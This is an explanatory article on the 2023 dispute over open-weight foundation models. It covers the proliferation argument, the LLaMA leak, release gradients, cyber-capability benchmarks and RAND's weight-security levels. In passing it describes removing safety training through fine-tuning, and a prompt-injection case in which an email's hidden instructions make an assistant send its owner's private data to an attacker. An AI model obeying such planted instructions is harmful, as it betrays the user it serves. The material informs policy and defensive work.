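# The proliferation problem and the 2023 dispute over regulating open-source foundation models

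## Model weights, ways of releasing them, and the events of 2023

A foundation model is a machine learning model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, which underlies ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2. Both were released in 2023, but OpenAI kept GPT-4 under its own control and let people send it requests, while Meta put Llama 2 online for download. That year a group of AI governance researchers argued that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release or theft, so any control has to come before release. Open-source advocates answered that requiring official permits would concentrate the technology in a few large companies and make it less safe.

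### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Training produces, for the most part, a very long list of numbers called the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training algorithm adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well at its training task. For a language model, that task is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Running the finished model is called inference. A language model generates text by predicting the next token, adding it to the input, and predicting again, so a page takes several hundred predictions.

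Model weights can't be used without code. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) distinguish the weights from three pieces of code: the architecture, which fixes the model's structure; the inference code, which runs the model; and the training code, which produces the weights. In practice, someone who has the architecture and the weights has nearly everything needed to run the model, because inference code is easy to write, a chatbot can write it, and it need not match the developer's own. Training code and training data matter for reproducing or improving the model but aren't needed to use it.

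Model weights are stored in ordinary files that anyone who has them can copy. Seger and colleagues wrote that these files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and that people can share them easily and without a trace. A file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. The largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes, so the 2023 figure is out of date for the largest models. Files that large are still fairly easy to copy, since 810 gigabytes takes about 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

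Copying a model's weights is therefore much cheaper than training the model. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, and they cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. The cost of running a model lies between those of copying and training, and depends on the model's size. Meta's paper *LLaMA* reported that its 13-billion-parameter model can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) and that it beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs even at one byte per weight, or about $200,000 of chips, not counting servers, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025).

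Solaiman and colleagues use such figures to distinguish release from access, since a developer may publish a model that many people still have no practical means to use. The point is fair, and not everyone can run a frontier model at home. But hardware does little to stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can rent GPUs by the hour. The barrier also weakens over time. Developers can reduce the hardware needed by storing weights at lower precision or by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Solaiman and colleagues mention distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that run on a personal computer.

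Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. It takes far less data and computing than the original training. Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate course in machine learning teaches enough to do it, though practice helps when something goes wrong. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can use it to reverse that training on a private machine where nobody is watching. When a customer fine-tunes through the developer's own service, the developer can at least inspect the data.

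### The gradient of release

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, examined how developers released generative systems from 2018 to 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges their release methods in six steps, rather than dividing them into only "open" and "closed".

| Step | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
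| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged release | Larger versions over several months, while the developer studies misuse | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted access | Use through a website or chat program, on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| API access | A programming interface for queries and sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some components, such as training data, held back | OPT-175B (Meta) |
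| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Solaiman placed each system by its first release, and several have moved since. For example, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and by 2023 anyone could download it. Hosted access and API access are the main forms of structured access, in which people use a model through a service that the developer controls and never receive the weights. The developer can tighten the rules, cut off a customer or shut the service down. Once a model reaches either of the last two steps in the table, its developer cannot move it back to an earlier one.

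Developers separately choose who gets access, and can restrict either a website or a download to approved applicants. Solaiman thought this restriction worked badly for downloads, because the developer cannot see whether an approved user sends the weights to someone else. She could point to a case from 2022, when Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights later, and the weights leaked after 12 days. Her paper came out in February 2023, the same month Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers for download.

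At the end of 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, revised the scale to seven steps. It dropped staged release, made fine-tuning through an API a separate step, and divided fully open models by whether their terms of use forbid anything. BLOOM, a multilingual model that Solaiman had counted as fully open, falls in the restricted group. The paper called any model with widely available weights an "open foundation model", which means the same as "open-weight model". Seger and colleagues used "open-source" for roughly the same group, including Llama 2. The software definition of that term is stricter, requiring that anyone may use, study, modify and share the product for any purpose, and the difference later mattered for legal exemptions.

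Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, had stayed closed. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's competition regulator that open release was the most common approach among publicly disclosed models in August 2023. The two findings are compatible because the regulator's counts releases regardless of how powerful the models are. The 2023 dispute was mostly about the most powerful models.

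### Two meanings of "license"

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before developing or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the printed record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The proposal with the most detailed reasoning came from GovAI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, limited the proposal to frontier AI models, which it defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It suggested that licensing might cover the deployment of such models and perhaps their development.

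A model license sets a developer's terms for using its model. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), LLaMA's license was noncommercial and meant for research. Llama 2's license allows commercial use but excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer has to find violators and enforce the terms itself, through copyright and contract. Even when enforcement succeeds, it may remove only one copy of the model. After LLaMA leaked, Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy as copyright infringement, and the user's page went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

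A government license binds the developer before release, while a model license binds the user afterwards. A person can therefore oppose government licensing and still attach a model license to everything they publish.

### The events of 2023

- February 24: Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, with access for researchers whom it approved case by case. Within about a week someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them.
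- May 16: The Senate subcommittee heard Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone.
- July 6: GovAI researchers and co-authors from several other institutions published "Frontier AI Regulation", which named the spread of models beyond anyone's control as one of three problems that regulators would face.
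- July 18: Meta released Llama 2, in partnership with Microsoft, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This time it offered the weights to the public, for commercial use as well.
- September 29: GovAI published the report by Seger and colleagues, who concluded that some future models would be too risky to open-source, at least at first.
- October 30: President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among much else it told the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights and to report to him.
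- October 31: Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in defense of openness in AI. It had more than 1,500 signatures a week later.
- November 1 and 2: The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders discussed the risks of the most capable models.
- December: Negotiators for the European Union agreed on the AI Act. Bommasani and colleagues, writing that month, understood it to exempt open foundation models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of the computing that goes into training.

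### The two sides and the people between them

Within days of the LLaMA leak, a newsletter of March 8, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023), described a disagreement between researchers who wanted outsiders to examine the systems for flaws and critics who feared that openness would help bad actors manipulate them. By the autumn, supporters of restrictions on the most capable models were largely governance researchers, with GovAI at the center, and some of the companies that sold access to closed models. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, acknowledged that these ties raised a natural worry about bias toward company interests and called the suspicion healthy.

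Meta was the most prominent company on the other side. Groups that built or hosted open models, such as EleutherAI and Hugging Face, took the same side, as did academic critics of government licensing, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's view that licensing would increase concentration and might make the risks worse.

Many people fit neither description, including several whom the press and their opponents assigned to one. Mozilla wanted AI regulation and wrote that open source is not a panacea. Seger and colleagues held that open-sourcing had so far done substantially more good than harm, for both AI and other software. Anderljung and colleagues called the open release of models below the frontier an important public good and left open whether government licensing was warranted or feasible yet. Bommasani and colleagues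 supported open models but also wanted public money for monitoring their risks.

In a June 6 letter to Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley acknowledged that open models expose flaws to people who can fix them and keep a few corporations from dominating the field (U.S. Senate, 2023). But they rebuked Meta for releasing LLaMA with so little protection, because bad actors would always have the model.

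There was little dispute about that last point. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that developers who release weights give up control over what others do with them. They disagreed with GovAI about how much danger this adds to what people can already do with closed models and search engines, and about whether a restriction at the point of release would reduce it.

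## The proliferation problem: why control was said to have to come before release

Both sides agreed that a developer cannot take published weights back. Getting from there to the conclusion that someone should check a model before its release takes several more steps, and some are stronger than others. Anderljung and colleagues supplied most of them in July 2023, in a passage on what they called the proliferation problem: the spread of a model or its capabilities to people whom neither the developer nor a regulator can control. They wrote it as continuous prose and leaned on other parts of their paper. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

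1. Training an advanced model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one.
2. Models spread because developers publish them, because thieves take them, and because other developers reproduce them.
3. Nobody can recall or repair the copies once they have spread.
4. Developers and users may discover a model's dangerous capabilities only after its release.
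5. Some future models could have capabilities that cause severe harm.
6. So the checks have to come before release, while the developer can still hold the model back.

Seger and colleagues made much the same case that autumn and were the bluntest about recall, writing that open-sourcing has no "undo" function.

### Training is expensive and running is cheap

Seger and colleagues estimated the cost of training and running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was much cheaper to build than the frontier models of 2023. Meta had reported using 1,720,320 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 GPUs to train it. A private customer could rent an A100 for about $2 an hour, and they assumed that Meta paid between $1 and $2, which gives a training cost of $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Running the model takes two A100s, because its weights take up about 129 gigabytes and each chip holds 80. Renting the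 pair costs about $4 an hour. Seger and colleagues estimated that each request with a 750-word prompt would cost 0.2 to 6 cents.

The money for the training run could therefore pay for between 28 million and 1.7 billion such prompts, depending on the estimates used. It could instead rent the two chips for 50 to 100 years. The real gap is wider, because the training figure covers only computing, not staff, data or failed experiments.

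The price of one prompt is a poor guide to the cost of misuse that takes millions of them. Seger and colleagues granted that running a model at very large scale takes a lot of computing, but argued that some harms, such as finding one critical vulnerability in infrastructure, may need only a few runs.

Prices from 2026 mostly support them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one attempt at a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a higher figure from October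 2026. Using Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, Epoch's researchers turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. These tasks cost far more than a prompt did in 2023, but only a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run.

The cost premise holds, though a misuser needs more than money. It also describes the cost gap at only one moment. Seger and colleagues cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022 because chips and algorithms had improved. The number of organizations that can afford to build a model of any given ability therefore keeps growing. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among their uncertainties. They wrote that if millions of people could one day build frontier models, governments might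 do better to regulate how people use them and protect against dangerous uses.

### How models had spread by 2023

Anderljung and colleagues backed the claim about spread with five examples.

| Original | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Pictures from it appeared on fake social media accounts | Immediate | Nvidia published it |
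| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold, a similarly capable open model | About 2 years | Other researchers reproduced it |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind), which did better on many benchmarks | About 7 months | A competitor reproduced the result |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Users posted the weights on several websites | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford University) | About 3 months | Training on an OpenAI model's outputs |

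They cautioned that the examples are "not necessarily typical" and that some of the spread may have been benign or beneficial. OpenFold, which needed much less training data than AlphaFold 2 and ran faster, seems clearly beneficial. Even so, they thought the cases showed a consistent history of capabilities spreading. Five cases chosen because the spread happened can't establish that, since the list would leave out any model that nobody managed to copy.

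The examples also differ in how much control anyone lost. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself, so a second large company gained GPT-3's abilities but criminals did not. The seven months run from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020 to December 2020, when DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, so outsiders learned of the reproduction 19 months after GPT-3's announcement.

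Alpaca's builders spent less than $600, but that figure excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA, whose weights they fine-tuned on sample outputs from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues noted that models built this way seem to fall short of the larger model's abilities.

The strongest evidence comes from the two cases in which people got the actual weights, StyleGAN and LLaMA, where the spread took a week or less. None of the five cases involved a break-in at a developer. For theft, Anderljung and colleagues relied on the general record of cybersecurity, in which both states and lone criminals have stolen comparably valuable files, and they expected thieves to try harder as models gained strategic value. They added that a model can be stolen before its release. A check at release comes too late for a model that has already been stolen, which was one of their reasons for suggesting that governments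 might license development as well as deployment, with security against theft as a condition.

### What a developer cannot undo

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the controls of structured access, as AISI notes. Whether the danger is equally permanent depends on the case.

Anyone can still download Llama 2, and Meta could not withdraw it today. Withdrawing it would hardly matter, though, since anyone looking for an uncontrolled model can find a much better one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 113. It gives 152 to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. Under a rule from Anderljung and colleagues that fits this case, a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk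 of harm compared with doing without it.

A released model can remain dangerous after better ones appear. If developers offer the better models only through their own services, the old one is still the best that a misuser can run privately. If some of the better models have open weights, those now pose the danger. Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after the frontier has moved past it, and only better defenses make it safer. People can also keep improving an old model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools.

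A second hard case is a release that most hosts delete. Stanford took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for replicating it stayed on GitHub. Deletion stops people who would only have tried the model if it were easy to find, and probably stops companies that care about operating legally. It doesn't stop people who already have a copy or are willing to look for one. If the feared harm comes from large numbers of casual users, as with harassment using fake images, removing a model from the main sites may undo a fair part of the damage. Removal does almost nothing against a single determined group, because the developer can reduce the number of copies but can't know whether any remain.

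Third, someone might find a serious flaw a year after release. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat a light risk assessment about every three months and keep the ability to roll back a deployed model at short notice. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do both, but a developer that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version. Seger and colleagues pointed out that people who build on ordinary open-source software often fail to install updates, even when the license requires it, and that people who build on models have a further reason not to. Software updates usually protect the person who installs them, whereas a model's safety update often removes something the model could do before. People who want an image generator to produce nudes will keep the old version, and so will anyone planning to cause harm.

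Some flaws hurt the user. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an email contains hidden instructions that make an AI assistant send its owner's private data to the attacker. Users have good reason to install a fix, so it is too strong to say that these flaws "cannot be patched". The fix would spread slowly and unevenly, as fixes for other software do.

AISI notes that open-weight models also have benefits, since people can build on one knowing that its provider can't alter or retire it, and can run it without sending data to anyone. These benefits come from the same loss of control that creates the risk, so a developer that kept the power to recall a model would remove them.

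### Dangers that come to light after release

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why a developer may not know what it is releasing. Particular abilities can improve suddenly as models grow, although they acknowledged that researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a general model on every possible task. Users keep finding new techniques, some very simple, such as telling a language model to reason step by step. Flaws can also go unnoticed, as when a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, harmlessly, years after the model first became available. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in a footnote that people may learn how important it was to contain a model only after it has spread.

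A more worrying example came in 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June under a permissive license and announced GLM-5.3 in August, advertising "emergent" cyber capabilities. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, quotes Z.ai's statement that both models have the same base and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. If so, an accurate test of GLM-5.2 in June could still have missed what two more months of training would add. Most people who download a model lack Z.ai's staff and computing power, so they could not necessarily have done the same, but further training can make the weights more capable than the published version.

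If tests often miss dangerous capabilities, a test before release will sometimes pass a dangerous model, and nobody will be able to recall it. The six steps obscure this problem. Because dangers may be discovered late and a release can't be reversed, the argument supports a long period of controlled use more than it supports a pass-or-fail test. Anderljung and colleagues seem to have seen this. For a model in which assessors have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, they suggested careful monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the category with no additional restrictions.

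Z.ai voluntarily did something similar on a smaller scale. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was calling it the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks. Such a waiting period is easiest for a company that can earn money from a hosted service in the meantime. A university group or a small nonprofit would find a year of monitored access much harder to pay for.

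The premise about severe harm was a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues said that 2023 models did not appear to have dangerous capabilities such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or launching unprecedented cyberattacks. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could have them, though they called the probability ambiguous. The forecast has held up fairly well in cybersecurity. AISI reported that two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. But Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledged that finding vulnerabilities might eventually help defenders more than attackers, so a jump in capability doesn't by itself mean that severe harm will follow. It also doesn't show how much a released model adds to what attackers can already do.

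### How far the conclusion reached

Anderljung and colleagues credited open release with lowering the cost of advanced AI and with letting academics study larger models than they otherwise could, which helps the public hold developers to account. They did not conclude that developers should stop publishing models. They compared restrictions on frontier models to an embargo in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a vulnerability keeps it quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it. Developers would likewise hold back the dangerous capabilities only until they could show that safe deployment was feasible.

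They were also cautious about government licenses, which they thought suited only the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks, and that a licensing regime might concentrate power in the companies that held licenses.

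The number of developers affected depends on where the threshold is set. One option they discussed was a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, more than any model was thought to have used at the time. They noticed that someone could publish a model just under the threshold and another developer could train it further until it crossed. Their possible solution was to put minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computing. Two orders of magnitude less would be 10<sup>24</sup>, and Epoch AI's estimates put several later open-weight models above that, including Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A rule aimed at a handful of frontier companies could therefore put minimal requirements on many of the main open-weight releases.

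### How quickly others catch up

Keeping weights private does not stop reproduction. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models available only through an API spread more slowly, but that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. They explained that many of the most capable models used simple algorithms and freely available data. They counted a model as reproduced when another developer, open or closed, had produced one that performed at least as well.

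GPT-4 fits their estimate. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Reasoning models, the next big step, spread faster. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up on WeirdML.

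The broadest recent measurement is from May 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date on which the best model in existence had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. They used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores on the same day averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

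Epoch AI warned that its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 are a reason to take the first warning seriously. Axios reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which would mean no lag, but it was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined cyber index.

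Open models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Fable 5, had reached 60.

AISI's study covered only cybersecurity, and AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The main network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model had ten runs at it. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence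 because there were fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. AISI's tests through most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

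Most of the recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months, compared with the one to two years estimated in 2023. The recent estimates also use a stricter standard, since they count only reproductions that anyone can download. Anderljung and colleagues probably underestimated how fast capabilities would spread, though these averages are of little use for predicting how fast any one leap will be reproduced. AISI cautioned that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026 as quickly.

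Faster reproduction makes the proliferation problem worse and also weakens the proposed solution. If a regulator keeps one company's model off the internet and a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent six months later, the check has delayed public access to such a model by six months. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. That could help a lot in cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw once they know of it, and less where defenses take years to build.

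Governments would gain at most a delay unless they also applied the check to the followers, and several of the leading ones are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall a downloaded model but still opposes an American ban on open weights. He argues that a ban would leave the world's users with Chinese models that may be more dangerous, and that the United States should pay its own developers to build safer ones. Even if the cost gap and the permanence of release are both real, they don't refute him, because neither determines what a developer in another country will publish.

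## Leaked, stolen and copied models

A model can get out without its developer deciding to release it, which bypasses any check before release. Someone may leak weights they received in confidence, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, or break in and steal them. A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and wanted it to reach researchers who couldn't afford large amounts of computing. Meta argued that restricted access to large language models had held back work on their bias, toxicity and false statements. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories around the world could apply, and Meta gave the model's weights to those it approved.

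A week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, and the model was soon available through several torrents. A torrent lets users download pieces of a large file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link.

*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, published one of GitHub's notices and cautioned people against uploading the weights. The requests removed some copies from well-known sites, but in June two senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world.

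It is less clear who leaked it. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reasoned that the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access. Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". That would fit either an approved researcher who passed the files on or an applicant who got approval under false pretenses.

The leak confirmed Solaiman's doubts about limiting downloads to approved applicants, because one dishonest recipient is enough to leak the files. If, for illustration, each of 1,000 recipients independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

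As far as anyone has shown, nobody had to defeat Meta's security to leak the model, so the leak is poor evidence of how well OpenAI or Google could prevent the theft of weights that never leave their own systems. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks therefore seem to have come from people the developer had given the weights to.

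### The senators' letter

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley led the subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. In their letter of June 6, they told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the leak had been predictable and that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked him nine questions and gave him nine days to answer. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the files from spreading, and whether it had sent takedown notices.

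The senators also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted test environment instead of the weights, and whether it had any guidelines on when a model was too capable to make public. Both questions apply equally to companies that publish their weights on purpose.

In their letter to Meta, the senators cited little harm from LLaMA itself. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca, which was built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The more serious abuses in the letter, such as malware and financial fraud, came from ChatGPT, a closed product, and the pornographic deepfakes came from Stable Diffusion, which its developer had released deliberately. The senators also reported that LLaMA wrote a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. The comparison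 shows that Meta had released LLaMA with few protections, but training it to refuse would have helped less than the senators implied, since fine-tuning can undo that training.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat. In the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, its policy analyst Adam Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the politics of intimidation. He thought open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and sellers of proprietary software see it as competition. If the senators hoped to make Meta more cautious about giving out weights, they failed, as Meta released Llama 2 to the public six weeks later.

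### How long it takes to copy a model

The weights of the largest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, take up 129 gigabytes. A thief could copy them over a line of one gigabit per second in about 17 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from 2026, has roughly a trillion weights. Copying them over the same line would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes if each weight is stored in one byte, or about 67 minutes at half a byte each.

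RAND nevertheless counted size as an advantage for defenders, because a developer can watch for very large transfers or make them impossible. If the machine that holds the weights could send out no more than one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to move 1,000 gigabytes. Ordinary text answers would still get through, because at about four bytes per token the same line carries some 30,000 tokens a second. Limits would be harder to set for a large service, which runs many copies of its model and sends images as well as text, but they would still be workable because an answer is so much smaller than the whole model.

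### Licensing development as well as deployment

Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing development as well as deployment, partly because models could be stolen before release. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could steal the weights in the weeks between the end of training and the release decision, and refusing permission to deploy the model would not then stop the service from running it.

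Anderljung and colleagues also gave reasons unrelated to theft. Developers use new models internally and give them to paid testers before launch, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. A company might also never deploy a model and instead use it to develop inventions to sell.

Besides protecting its models from theft, a company with a development license might have to keep registers of risks and incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies so that smaller organizations could afford to comply. Their precedents included the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires Americans who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, pass security checks and accept inspections. The comparison is apt because possession alone creates a risk in both cases. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't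 detect the theft by finding something missing.

Because of the same worry, they thought that if a model posed severe risks that no safeguard could reduce enough, its developer should not deploy it, should secure it against theft, and should consider deleting it.

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and to give access only to staff whose jobs required it. The commitments included no inspector and no penalty for breaking them. Because the promise covered unreleased weights, companies could still release models openly, and Meta signed three days after publishing Llama 2.

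In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To be licensed, companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report incidents. Oddly, given the June letter, the senators did not include protecting the weights among these conditions. They proposed to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries through export controls and sanctions. These measures restrict people who knowingly transfer a model but do little to prevent theft.

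### RAND's security levels

None of these documents specified how much security would be enough. RAND researchers tried to, after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
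| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever opportunity they find |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies, which can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. A company at SL1 mostly buys good commercial products and uses them properly. At SL2 it keeps the weights exclusively on servers rather than employees' devices, and hires outsiders to look for weaknesses. RAND considered the company's own staff one of the biggest remaining risks at this level. At SL3 few people have access to the weights, and those who do work through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage, a compulsory delay that gives someone time to review activity,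 and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data.

RAND offered the levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. They rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about what criminals could do than about what states could. RAND thought it might be underestimating the threat, since advanced attackers usually stay in a system undetected for years, and national security experts told its researchers that most such attacks never become public. The known leaks came from trusted recipients, but this is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had broken in.

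### What developers say about their own security

VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that it gives outsiders its most capable models only through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". API-only access prevents a leak like LLaMA's, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to break in and steal the weights. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk given after RAND's report and published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. A lab that did so would fall short of SL2. The speaker was estimating from the outside, since companies publish little about their practices.

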